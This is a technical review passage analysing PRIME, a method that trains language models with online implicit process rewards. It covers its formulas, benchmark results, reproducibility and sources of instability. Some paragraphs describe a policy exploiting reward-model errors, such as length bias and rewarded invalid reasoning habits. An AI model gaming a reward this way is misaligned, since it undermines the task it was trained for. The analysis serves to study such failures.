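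Cui and colleagues say in the text that the calculation uses the "averaged implicit process rewards", and their version of the formula for GRPO divides each response's reward by its length. The baseline is therefore most sensibly read as the average reward per token of the other responses. In the example, it would be −0.01, and the first token's advantage would rise by only 0.03.

A per-token baseline is subtracted once for every remaining token. Without a discount, the process part of the first token's advantage therefore equals the response's length times its average token reward minus the baseline. This can favor a response with a lower total PRM score. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, so each one's baseline is the other's average token reward. One has 1,200 tokens and a total reward of −0.6, or −0.0005 per token. The other has 400 tokens and a total of −0.4, or −0.001 per token.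 The shorter response has the higher total, but it gets 400 × −0.0005 = −0.2 at its first token, while the longer one gets 1,200 × 0.0005 = +0.6.

This baseline does more than reduce noise. The amount it subtracts depends on the response's length, which the policy controls, so the proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged does not apply.

It also weakens an argument about the PRM's loss. Cui and colleagues point out that the PRM can't fit the labels exactly, because both of its language models assign probabilities that add up to 1. They argue that its reward will be off by a constant that depends only on the prompt, and that this constant disappears when PRIME compares a response with the others. The constant cancels if PRIME compares whole-response rewards, but if it compares averages per token, the constant cancels only when the responses have the same length. The DPO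 loss removes the constant altogether, but in a 96-step pilot the policy reached an average of 32.4% with DPO and 32.3% with cross-entropy. The team kept cross-entropy because it uses less memory.

### The policy update

The policy trains on the advantages with PPO's clipped objective, which it maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

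The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. It is needed because PRIME takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses (a run of 800 iterations had 3,200 steps), and the policy has changed slightly after the first.

With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the policy gradient once its probability is 20% higher than before the update, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability is 20% lower. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient that corrects it is not clipped. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, and so how much the next batch will differ from the data the PRM was trained on. With the KL coefficient at 0, nothing in the loss limits how far the policy drifts over many iterations.

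### Does the PRM need a head start?

Reward models usually go through their own training stage before reinforcement learning begins. PRIME skips this stage, and Cui and colleagues tested whether skipping it hurts performance. They trained a PRM called EurusPRM, starting from Eurus-2-7B-SFT, on about 500,000 additional responses with outcome labels. They then ran PRIME with EurusPRM in place of the untrained copy, still updating it online. The run with the untrained copy did much better in both training reward and test accuracy.

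Cui and colleagues suggest that the untrained PRM suffers less from distribution shift because it trains only on the policy's own responses. EurusPRM's training data fits this explanation. They list Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B among the models that wrote it, but the policy wrote none of it. EurusPRM may have learned which features separate correct from wrong answers in other models' writing, and then had to unlearn some of them. Starting from zero may also be safer because a new PRM can't mislead the policy before it has learned anything. Separating these explanations would require an experiment with a PRM pretrained on the policy's own responses.

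The size of the PRM made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% on six maths benchmarks when trained with PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimise, but their reward models were fixed. A PRM that trains on every batch may not need the extra capacity, though these small differences don't rule out a modest benefit.

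### Reward or baseline?

An implicit PRM could also replace PPO's critic. The sum $q_{t-1}$ of the token rewards before token $t$ would then serve as a baseline instead of a reward. Cui and colleagues compared both uses with the plain REINFORCE algorithm, which gives every token the raw label as its advantage. The table shows average accuracy after 240 steps on seven maths and programming benchmarks. The last column excludes AIME 2024 because that benchmark is so small.

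| Method | Advantage of token $t$ | Average | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $r_o(y)$ | 36.0% | 40.8% |
| Ordinary critic as baseline | $r_o(y) - V(y_{<t})$ | 35.8% | 40.2% |
| Implicit PRM as baseline | $r_o(y) - q_{t-1}$ | 36.6% | 40.0% |
| Implicit PRM as reward | $r_o(y) + r_t + \dots + r_T$ | 37.8% | 42.9% |

Neither baseline helped much, and outside AIME both did slightly worse than no baseline. Using the PRM as a reward gave the only clear improvement. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better than value models in reinforcement learning for language models, and that a critic is not worth using. But the evidence on the critic is mixed, because PPO with PRIME's rewards and a critic scored 39.4%, compared with 37.8% for REINFORCE with PRIME. PRIME uses the leave-one-out baseline because it did better than both without needing a critic.

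The last two rows of the table are more alike than they look. All the token rewards add up to the whole-response reward $r(y)$, so the rewards from token $t$ onward equal $r(y) - q_{t-1}$. The advantage in the last row is therefore

$$r_o(y) + r(y) - q_{t-1}$$

which is the advantage in the row above it plus $r(y)$. For the three-token response with a label of 1, using the PRM as a baseline gives 1, 0.98 and 1.01. Using it as a reward gives 1.03, 1.01 and 1.04. The differences between tokens are identical, and every token has gained 0.03, the PRM's score for the response as a whole.

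The running sum $q_{t-1}$ depends only on tokens that the policy has already written, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. On average, undiscounted process rewards therefore train the policy towards a high total of $r_o(y) + r(y)$, the verifier's label plus a learned score for the whole response, even though the rewards are dense. The token-level detail affects only the noise in the gradient. Less noise can speed up learning, but the PRM-as-baseline run had the same token-level detail and gained almost nothing, so the benefit in that comparison seems to have come from the whole-response score.

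A learned score for the whole response can add information even when the verifier is always right. The verifier gives two correct responses the same label, but the PRM can score one lower because it resembles responses that usually fail. The PRM could also score it lower because of its wording or length.

Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as a form of potential-based reward shaping, a technique from the 1990s that adds to each step's reward the change in some function of the current state, called the potential. Shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. PRIME's token rewards are the changes in $q_t$, so $q_t$ serves as the potential. However, the guarantee that the best policy stays the same requires the added rewards to have the same total for every response to a prompt, which usually means resetting the potential to zero at the end. PRIME doesn't reset it, so the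 total is $r(y)$, which differs between responses. PRIME's process rewards can therefore change which policy is best, which could help or hurt. The version that uses the PRM as a baseline does satisfy the condition.

### Where the process rewards push the policy

Since the process rewards amount on average to $r(y)$, it is possible to work out what they reward. The following derivation goes a step beyond what Cui and colleagues wrote. It assumes no discount and leaves out the baseline. Averaged over responses from the policy $\pi_\theta$, the reward is

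$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing both probabilities inside the logarithm by $\pi_\theta(y)$ changes nothing, and it splits the average into two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \beta\left[\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)\,\right]$$

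The policy can raise this quantity by moving closer to the PRM, which shrinks the second divergence, or by moving away from the reference model, which increases the first. PRIME's default reference is the starting model, so the first term rewards the policy for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.05, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would lower the reward for doing so. If the policy's responses are on average 20 units of log-probability away from the starting model, the first term adds 1 to the average reward, as much as a correct answer does.

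Moving the policy towards the PRM helps only if the PRM favours good solutions. Yuan and colleagues found that an implicit PRM trained with cross-entropy solved far fewer problems than its reference model, so it would be wrong to think of the PRM as a better policy that the policy is copying. The policy gets rewards only for responses it writes, and PRIME's verifier also labels those responses, so the PRM's influence is always checked.

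The choice of reference model determines whether the rewards ever stop pushing the policy toward the responses the PRM favors. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the starting model gives them equal probability. The PRM has learned to give A a probability of 0.8, and for simplicity this stays fixed. The table shows the rewards for A and B as the policy changes, first with the starting model as the reference and then with the current policy.

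| Policy's probability of A | Rewards for A and B, starting model as reference | Rewards for A and B, current policy as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.024, −0.046 | +0.024, −0.046 |
| 0.8 | +0.024, −0.046 | 0, 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.024, −0.046 | −0.006, +0.035 |

If the reference is the starting model, the rewards never change, so the policy keeps being rewarded for A until it writes nothing else, well past the 0.8 probability that the PRM gives A. If the reference is the current policy, the rewards fall to zero once the policy matches the PRM and change sign if it goes further. In real training the PRM keeps changing, because each batch of labels moves it away from the reference again. By this argument the current policy is still the safer choice, since the process rewards then measure only what the PRM has learned that the policy hasn't.

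Cui and colleagues tested both the current policy and the starting model as the reference, and found that the policy's training reward was similar over a few hundred steps. They don't report test accuracy or the diversity of the policy's responses for this comparison, and a push that never stops would be most likely to harm diversity. They see advantages to each reference. An implicit PRM's running sum is an average over completions by the reference model, so the current policy is the natural choice if that sum is meant to describe the policy's own chances. The policy's probabilities are also already available from the rollouts, whereas the starting model has to process every response separately. Keeping the starting model makes it possible to compute a KL penalty, but PRIME's default settings don't use one.

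## How large are PRIME's gains, and what causes them?

The main evidence for PRIME is a pair of training runs by Cui and colleagues, both starting from Eurus-2-7B-SFT. One run used RLOO with the verifier's labels as its only reward, and the other added PRIME's process rewards. The settings were the same, but the labels-only run stopped at step 240, while the PRIME run continued to step 592.

### Training reward and test accuracy

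The researchers tracked the average verifier label on the training problems during both runs, smoothed over ten steps. PRIME needed 40% as many steps as RLOO to reach the same average, which they call a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. PRIME's final average was also 6.9% higher. This is probably a relative increase, worth about three percentage points, because the plotted averages only run from about 0.36 to 0.50.

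The test set consisted of seven benchmarks: AIME, MATH-500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, AMC (a school competition easier than AIME), and two sets of programming problems, LeetCode and LiveCodeBench. The table gives accuracy with one answer per problem.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | RLOO, step 240 | PRIME, step 240 | PRIME, step 592 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
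| AMC | 30.1% | 47.0% | 50.6% | 57.8% |
| MATH-500 | 66.2% | 73.2% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| Minerva Math | 32.7% | 36.4% | 39.3% | 38.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8% | 35.4% | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| LeetCode | 21.7% | 28.3% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Average, as published | 28.8% | 36.9% | 41.0% | 43.9% |

The published RLOO average is 36.9%, but the seven scores behind it average 38.1%. The other averages match their scores to within about 0.1 points. Either the RLOO average or one of its scores must be wrong, and the paper's September 2025 revision leaves both unchanged. PRIME's lead over RLOO at step 240 is 4.1 points using the published averages, but 2.9 if RLOO's average is recalculated from its scores.

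The discrepancy also affects the claim about sample efficiency. PRIME's test average was 36.8% at step 80 and 36.5% at step 160. If RLOO's average at step 240 was 36.9%, PRIME nearly matched it in a third of the steps, which fits the 2.5-fold figure. If RLOO's average was 38.1%, PRIME passed it only after step 160, and its efficiency gain on the test set was at most 1.5-fold. The 2.5-fold figure describes the training reward and may not carry over to test accuracy.

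### 15.1 points or 16.7?

Cui and colleagues report average improvements of 15.1% and 16.7%, both of which are percentage-point differences between the starting model and PRIME at step 592. The first figure covers all seven benchmarks (28.8 to 43.9), and the second covers only the five mathematics benchmarks (32.2 to 48.9). The seven-benchmark figure is lower because the programming scores rose by only about 11 points.

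Reinforcement learning on labels alone also improves the model a lot, so neither figure measures what the process rewards add. By step 240, PRIME had gained 12.2 points over the starting model. The labels-only run had gained 8.1 or 9.3, depending on which RLOO average is right. So roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of PRIME's improvement by then would have happened without the process rewards.

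PRIME's average rose by another 2.9 points between steps 240 and 592. Almost three-quarters of that rise came from AIME and AMC, the two small competition sets.

The paper's abstract also claims that the final model beats Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which the Qwen team trained from the same base, on seven benchmarks with 10% as much training data. It beats that model on six of the seven, but scored 79.2% against 79.8% on MATH-500, a difference of three problems. Two of the six wins are on programming, where the Qwen model, a mathematics specialist, scored below 12%. The 10% figure counts only fine-tuning examples, 230,000 against 2.5 million. For reinforcement learning, PRIME used more problems (150,000 against 66,000) but fewer responses (about 600,000 against 2.1 million).

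These early-2025 results for a 7-billion-parameter model are more useful for comparing training methods than for measuring what such models can do. In a later experiment, Cui and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Before they trained it further, it averaged 48.9% on the same five mathematics benchmarks, matching the 7B model's average after PRIME.

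### Other algorithms

PRIME's process rewards can be added to other reinforcement learning algorithms by changing the advantage formula. Cui and colleagues tried this with REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO, again training for 240 steps. The last column of the table leaves out AIME.

| Algorithm | Labels only | With PRIME | Gain in points | Gain without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% (38.1% from the scores) | 41.0% | 4.1 (2.9) | 3.3 |
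| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

PRIME's gain with GRPO is the least convincing. More than half of the gain comes from two AIME problems, and PRIME lowered the scores on Minerva Math and LiveCodeBench.

The consistency of PRIME's gains across algorithms is better evidence than any single result. Across four algorithms and seven benchmarks, PRIME scored higher in 24 of 28 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in two, both with GRPO. On MATH-500, it gained between 1.8 and 5.0 points with all four algorithms. The comparisons are not independent, since each algorithm's seven scores come from a single pair of runs, but a pattern this consistent would be unlikely if process rewards had no effect.

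### How much could be noise?

Cui and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for their reinforcement learning experiments, and the only random seed they give is for the fine-tuning stage. Reinforcement learning results can vary noticeably between runs with the same settings, so a gap of two or three points from one pair of runs is hard to interpret by itself.

Each AIME 2024 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Both methods solved six problems at step 240. PRIME solved six at step 80, four at step 160, six at step 240, five at step 320 and eight at step 592, so the AIME score of any single checkpoint is a poor measure of its performance. The revised paper reduces this noise by averaging over 16 sampled answers per problem. With this averaging, PRIME leads at step 240 by 17.3% to 15.4% on AIME and by 49.2% to 43.8% on AMC. The AIME lead amounts to nine more correct answers out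 of 480.

The MATH-500 comparison is less noisy. If we treat the two scores at step 240 as independent samples of 500 problems, their difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so PRIME's 5.0-point lead is suggestive but not conclusive. The uncertainty from the choice of problems is somewhat smaller than that because both models answered the same ones. Variation between training runs would add uncertainty, but it can't be estimated from one run of each.

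A more basic weakness of the original paper, from February 2025, was that the labels-only RLOO run stopped at step 240, so it might have caught up later. In the revision, both methods train for 800 steps, and PRIME leads by 3.7 points. This largely answers the objection, although the setup seems to differ from the main experiment. The plotted averages stay around 40% or below, whereas the main PRIME run had reached 43.9% by step 592.

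In a second new experiment, which used 16 responses per prompt instead of four, PRIME led by about 4.4 points. With 16 responses, the verifier's labels alone give a much less noisy update. If the process rewards helped mainly by reducing noise, PRIME's lead should have shrunk, but there is no sign that it did. This fits the advantage formula, in which undiscounted process rewards act on average as an extra score for the whole response. However, the PRM also had up to four times as much data per step in this run, so the lead may not have shrunk because the PRM became more accurate.

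The most detailed independent check is *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which scores the finished model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, alongside other models and reports error margins.

| Benchmark | Cui and colleagues, one answer | Cui and colleagues, average of 16 | *A Sober Look* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 24.2% | 17.8 ± 2.2% |
| AMC | 57.8% | 54.5% | 63.0 ± 3.9% |
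| MATH-500 | 79.2% | – | 80.1 ± 0.1% |
| Minerva Math | 38.6% | – | 37.5 ± 1.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 42.1% | – | 43.9 ± 0.3% |

The five-benchmark averages are almost the same, 48.9% and 48.5%, and the scores on the three larger sets agree to within two points, but the AIME score is lower by nearly three problems. The AMC columns may not cover the same problems. This evidence supports the model's overall score but leaves the claimed gain of more than 20 points on AIME in doubt.

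### Other models and rival methods

Cui and colleagues also ran PRIME on two base models, skipping the fine-tuning stage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B overtook its instruct version on mathematics within 32 steps, and Qwen2.5-32B did so within 16, though progress soon stalled. Neither experiment included a labels-only run. DeepSeek had already shown that reinforcement learning from a base model works well with outcome rewards, so these results don't show how much the process rewards contributed.

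The experiment with the 1.5B model has a partial baseline because it follows the settings of DeepScaleR, an open-source project that trained the same model in three stages with increasing limits on response length. After 330 steps of the first stage, PRIME raised the five-benchmark average from 48.9% to 52.0%. PRIME's training reward at that point was comparable to DeepScaleR's after 1,040 steps, but the published DeepScaleR logs were faulty, so the PRIME researchers estimated its training curve from a figure in a blog post. AIME 2024 is the only benchmark with a test score available for DeepScaleR's first stage, and PRIME scored slightly lower on it, at 32.1% against 33.9%.

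They also compared PRIME with VinePPO, which estimates the value of intermediate points in a solution by sampling continuations. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained for 96 steps, PRIME was more accurate at all six checkpoints, but its final lead was only 0.4 points (18.8% against 18.4%). Their accuracy is about equal, so PRIME's main advantage is its much shorter training time.

### What other teams found

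Several teams have since trained models with PRIME to compare it with their own methods. These comparisons are the closest thing to independent reproductions. The teams have an incentive to show their methods beating PRIME, but less incentive to understate PRIME's lead over plain outcome rewards.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) is the closest match to the original experiment because it also starts from Eurus-2-7B-SFT. PRIME averaged 36.0% on six benchmarks. The paper's own method, P2T, beat PRIME by 4.7 points and GRPO by 7.2, so PRIME scored about 2.5 points above GRPO. Cui and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gain of 1.7 points when they added PRIME to GRPO.

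Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, report a comparison over repeated runs, which the PRIME paper lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WebShop, a simulated shopping website where the model must find and buy an item that matches an instruction. The table gives success rates over three random seeds.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
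| Before training | 21.5% |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1% |
| PPO | 78.2 ± 4.5% |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7% |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8% |
| RLOO with their own method, iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8% |

If the margins are standard deviations, PRIME's 4.1-point lead over RLOO is more than three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. Its 1.4-point lead over GRPO is about one standard error, too small to distinguish the two methods. Liu and colleagues also used each method's best score on the validation tasks, which inflates every method's score. PPO's results varied enough between runs that a single run can be misleading.

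In these two studies, PRIME scored about one to five points higher than methods trained on outcome rewards alone. In the IPVRM experiments on mathematics, it scored slightly higher with some models and slightly lower with others. PRIME therefore seems to improve on outcome rewards alone in most cases, but the size of the gain depends on the model and the baseline.

### Does updating the PRM cause the gain?

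PRIME differs from RLOO in two ways, since it gives the policy a learned reward and keeps updating the model that supplies it. The main comparison between them therefore shows only that a PRM trained during the run is better than no PRM. Cui and colleagues argue that it tests updating anyway, because without updates their PRM would give every token a reward of zero and PRIME would reduce to RLOO. They are right about the reduction, but a PRM trained beforehand and then frozen might have done just as well.

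"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" tests the effect of updating by comparing two runs that began with the same policy and the same PRM, EurusPRM, which had been trained beforehand on outcome labels. One run kept the PRM's weights fixed, and the other updated them on every batch. The fixed PRM's accuracy at ranking pairs of correct and wrong responses started high and gradually declined, while the updated PRM's accuracy improved. The policy trained with the updated PRM also earned more training reward and scored higher on the tests.

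This experiment is direct evidence that updating helps, and it is the only one in the paper that isolates the effect of updating. The evidence is thin, though, because the results appear only as curves over a little more than 200 steps, with one run per condition. Cui and colleagues also do not discuss whether the policy trained with the fixed PRM still did better than one trained on labels alone. That comparison would show whether a fixed PRM is harmful or just less useful.

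The accuracy measure also has limits. Like any ranking measure, it can't detect badly calibrated or oversized scores. It applies to whole responses, so it doesn't test whether individual tokens get the right credit. It is also unclear from the description whether both responses in a pair answer the same problem. Suppose a PRM has learned only to recognise hard problems, and gives 0.2 to every response to a hard problem and 0.6 to every response to an easy one. Most correct responses are to easy problems, so this PRM would correctly order most pairs that combine a hard and an easy problem. But the leave-one-out baseline compares responses to the same problem, which would all have equal scores, so the PRM would add nothing to the update.

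Higher ranking accuracy did not reliably lead to a better policy. The untrained PRM starts at chance because it gives every response the same score, yet the run that used it beat both EurusPRM runs. The double-forward setting raised ranking accuracy but not the policy's reward. So the fixed PRM's declining accuracy shows that it was going stale, but it is weaker evidence that staleness held the policy back.

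Besides keeping the PRM current, updating trains it on the policy's own responses. The frozen EurusPRM never trained on these, because other models wrote all of its pretraining data. Two further runs would help separate the explanations. One would pretrain a PRM on responses from Eurus-2-7B-SFT and then freeze it. If that PRM still performed well, the mismatch between EurusPRM's pretraining data and the policy's responses would explain most of the frozen EurusPRM's weakness. The other would keep updating EurusPRM during the run, but on new responses from the starting policy, so it would get as much extra data as in PRIME without adapting to the policy as it changed.

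*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* further complicates the case for updating the PRM during reinforcement learning. Its method, P2T, takes token-level credit from an existing PRM that was trained to judge whether steps are correct, and keeps that PRM fixed. P2T still beat PRIME by 4.7 points from the same starting model. This doesn't contradict the EurusPRM experiment, because EurusPRM learned only from outcome labels. But it suggests that a PRM with better training labels can help more than one that is kept up to date, at least when both start from a 7B model already fine-tuned on mathematics.

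## What makes joint training unstable?

Updating the PRM on every batch keeps it close to the policy, but each model then learns from the other while both are changing. No published report seems to describe a PRIME run that diverged, though failed runs often go unpublished. The closest case is IPVRM, whose accuracy fell towards chance during online updating until its developers stabilised it. Researchers have measured few of the possible causes directly, so the argument for each rests mostly on PRIME's equations or on related methods.

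### A moving target

The PRM trains between iterations, so the same response can receive a different process reward from one iteration to the next. How much this misdirects the policy's training depends on how quickly the PRM's errors shrink relative to how quickly the policy learns.

A simplified model shows the trade-off. Suppose the PRM overrates responses that begin by restating the problem, a habit that makes no difference to success. Call the size of this error $w$, and let each PRM update remove a fraction $b$ of it. Each policy update moves the policy towards the habit by $a$ times the remaining error, so the total movement is

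$$aw + a(1-b)w + a(1-b)^2w + \dots = \frac{aw}{b}$$

If the PRM removes 10% of its error per iteration, the policy moves ten times as far in total as it did in the first iteration. If the PRM removes 50%, the policy moves only twice as far. A fixed PRM removes none of its error ($b = 0$), so the policy never stops moving. Correcting the PRM also doesn't undo the habit the policy has learned, because the verifier doesn't penalise it.

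This is a reason to update the PRM quickly, but a PRM that updates quickly also fits noise in the latest batch. If that noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the PRM's score in this model fluctuates with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{b/(2-b)}$, which is 0.23$\sigma$ when $b$ is 0.1 and 0.58$\sigma$ when $b$ is 0.5. The policy then trains on these fluctuations too.

Published learning rates give little guidance on how fast the PRM should learn relative to the policy. PRIME's learning rate for the PRM is twice the policy's. Wu and colleagues use 3 × 10⁻⁸ for their reward model, about 17 times lower than the 5 × 10⁻⁷ they use for the policy. Both choices could be sensible because the two reward models have different objectives. No published experiment seems to vary the ratio within one method. The double-forward test by Cui and colleagues suggests only that a single PRM update changes little.

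Joint training somewhat resembles adversarial training, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator trains on the generator's latest output while the generator trains to raise the score the discriminator gives it, and the two can oscillate without converging. The resemblance is limited because a discriminator's labels depend on an image's source. Whatever the generator does more often becomes evidence that an image is fake, so the two models' goals are opposed. PRIME's labels depend on whether the answer is correct, so when the policy solves more problems, the PRM can score those solutions highly and still fit its labels. The policy and the PRM conflict only over wrong responses that the PRM scores highly and correct ones that it scores low.

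Liu and colleagues argue that alternating updates to the policy and the process reward model makes training more stable, because both models learn from the same responses and the step rewards stay calibrated to the policy. This is a reasonable argument about preventing outdated rewards, but on WebShop their method's results varied more between seeds than RLOO's did, though three seeds are too few to compare the variation.

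Joint training may also collapse for reasons unrelated to the PRM. Large systems usually generate rollouts with one program, the sampler, and compute gradients with another, the trainer, and the two give slightly different probabilities. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) show in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that this mismatch adds a term to the update that pulls the trainer towards the sampler even when every response earns the same reward. The error compounds because the sampler gets the trainer's new weights after each step. Comparing responses within a group shrinks the term but doesn't remove it. Their remedy subtracts the term directly.

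Plain training stayed stable for 800 steps with mild mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, so mismatch matters mainly when the sampler runs at low numerical precision or lags behind the trainer. PRIME may be more affected if it uses the current policy as its reference model and takes the reference probabilities from the sampler, because the mismatch would then enter the reward. A labels-only run on the same software would show whether the PRM causes the instability.

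### When failures become rare

A PRM needs wrong responses to learn from, and the policy produces fewer of them as it improves. If the policy solves each training problem 90% of the time, about 102 of the 1,024 responses in a PRIME batch are wrong. PRIME's prompt filter drops the groups of four that are all correct, which leaves about 352 responses, 71% of them correct. If the policy solves each problem 98% of the time, about 80 responses remain, of which 20 are wrong. The filter therefore keeps the labels reasonably balanced, but the PRM has less data to train on as the policy improves.

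If the PRM trains on unfiltered data and almost every label is 1, the cross-entropy gradient is almost the same as the gradient for imitating the policy's responses, so the PRM drifts towards being a copy of the policy. If the reference is still the starting model, the process reward would then measure how much the policy has changed since training began, whether or not it became more accurate.

PRIME's published runs don't test what happens when wrong responses become scarce, because the average label on the training problems stayed at or below about 0.5 in the main comparison. The IPVRM failure does involve unbalanced labels, according to its developers. But the reward model in that run probably had too few correct responses, not too few wrong ones, because the policy, Llama-3.2-1B, solves few of the test problems. The problem of rare wrong responses is therefore still an inference.

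Weighting correct and incorrect responses equally helped to stabilise IPVRM and should work whichever kind is more common, but it can amplify verifier errors. If the verifier labels 15 of 16 responses correct, the remaining one counts as much as the other 15 together. If that label is mistaken, the error supplies half of the PRM's training signal from the prompt. Giving the policy harder problems as it improves avoids this, as long as harder problems with reliable answers are available.

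### Scores with no floor

An implicit PRM's token rewards have no lower limit, because the probability that the PRM gives a token can be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.05, as in PRIME. If the PRM gives the token a probability of 1, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the PRM gives it a probability of one in a billion, the reward is about −1.0, which cancels the verifier's reward for a correct answer.

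This asymmetry is sharpest when the reference is the current policy, because the policy mostly writes tokens to which it assigns high probability, and these leave little room for positive rewards. When the reference is the starting model, large positive rewards are also possible for tokens that the starting model would rarely have written.

*PRPO* (2026) proposes that training on process rewards alone collapses because the rewards fluctuate along a response and send conflicting signals, and that outliers, specifically large negative rewards, speed up the collapse. This hypothesis is based on observing runs that used only process rewards, so it may not apply to PRIME, where the advantage always includes the verifier's label.

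The PRM's own training has a similar weakness. Marek and Ryabinin, summarising earlier work, note that training a language model on fixed text with negative rewards can drive its log-probabilities towards minus infinity. A model that trains on its own samples is safer, since it stops generating a token once the token becomes unlikely. The implicit PRM lacks this protection because it trains on the policy's responses instead of its own, and the wrong responses have negative weights.

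PRIME does slow the fall in rewards for wrong responses, because it weights each wrong response in proportion to the sigmoid of its reward, which shrinks as the reward falls. But the sigmoid drops from 0.5 at a reward of 0 to about 0.02 only when the reward reaches −4, four times the size of the verifier's reward for a correct answer.

Because token rewards add up, their average can also favour one length over another. If the average is −0.001, a 500-token response totals −0.5 and a 1,500-token response totals −1.5. The short response gains an advantage of 1.0 regardless of quality, which is as large as the reward difference between a correct and a wrong answer. A positive average favours the long response, and the average can change sign as the PRM trains, so the favoured length can change too.

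*Stop Summation* (2025) found that summing the step scores of an ordinary PRM made training collapse from the start, while taking the minimum score allowed the policy to improve. PRIME also sums its rewards but doesn't collapse, probably because its rewards start at zero, can be negative as well as positive, and come with a verifier's label.

Normalising the rewards keeps their scale from drifting but can create new problems. PRIME's per-token baseline can favour longer responses. The GRPO formula that Cui and colleagues print has a larger problem, because its process advantage can be far larger than the verifier's. The formula subtracts the group's average reward per token from each token's reward, divides by the standard deviation of those averages, and sums over the rest of the response. For a 400-token response whose average is one standard deviation above the group's, the first token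 gets a process advantage of +400 without a discount, or about +98 with a discount of 0.99 per token. The verifier's part is only +1 for a correct response when two of four responses are correct.

The code may scale the values differently from the printed formula. Still, PRIME's gain was least convincing with GRPO, and an oversized process term is one possible explanation.

Dividing the whole process return by the response's length, or limiting its size across a batch, would avoid that multiplication. A floor on each token's reward would remove outliers, but the rewards would no longer add up to the response's total. Many teams also clip the gradient, as Wu and colleagues do for both models. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the weights but doesn't change the balance between the process rewards and the labels in the update.

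### A narrowing set of responses

The policy and the PRM learn from the same four responses to each prompt. If the policy settles on one method for a type of problem, the PRM is updated only on that method, and its scores for other methods become unreliable. The policy rarely tries those other methods, so training produces little data that could correct the scores.

In PRIME, the evidence for this comes from the runs that started from base models. They improved quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps, which Cui and colleagues say is "possibly" due to falling response diversity. They publish no measurement of diversity and leave the question to future work. A shortage of training problems is an unlikely cause, since 50 steps use 12,800 prompts, under 3% of the training set. But without a labels-only run from the same base models, the plateau could equally come from the learning rate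 or from having only four responses per prompt.

If diversity did fall, the policy would often give the same answer four times and learn nothing from the verifier. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) designed *VeriGate* to address this problem. PRIME's filter also drops maths prompts where this happens, so its process rewards can't provide the missing training signal.

PRIME's default settings do little to prevent this. Its KL coefficient is zero, and its process rewards favour moving away from the starting model. Possible remedies include a KL penalty, more responses per prompt, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping several next tokens likely. Wu and colleagues use an entropy bonus with a small coefficient. Counting the distinct answers per prompt, with and without process rewards, would be an easy first test of the explanation.

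### Wrong labels and lucky answers

A wrong outcome label distorts the PRM's update as well as the policy's, and the error then affects how the PRM scores later responses. If a solution to the ticket problem contained two mistakes that cancelled out and ended in 28 dollars, the PRM's first update would push up every token equally, including those in the faulty steps.

Random errors do limited damage. If the verifier flips 10% of its labels regardless of what a response contains, a type of solution that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 74% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 26% of the time. The gap shrinks, but the first type still appears more successful than the second.

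Systematic label errors are worse than random ones. If the verifier rejects correct answers written as fractions when the reference answer is a decimal, the PRM can learn to treat fractions as a sign of failure and penalise them even in problems where the verifier would have accepted them. Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning also cause systematic errors, because some invalid habits, such as guessing a pattern from two small cases, succeed more often than others. The PRM rewards such a habit according to how often it works and doesn't penalise it for being invalid. Cui and colleagues avoided many of these errors by cleaning their data in advance, but they didn't measure how label errors affect the PRM.

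### When models supply their own labels

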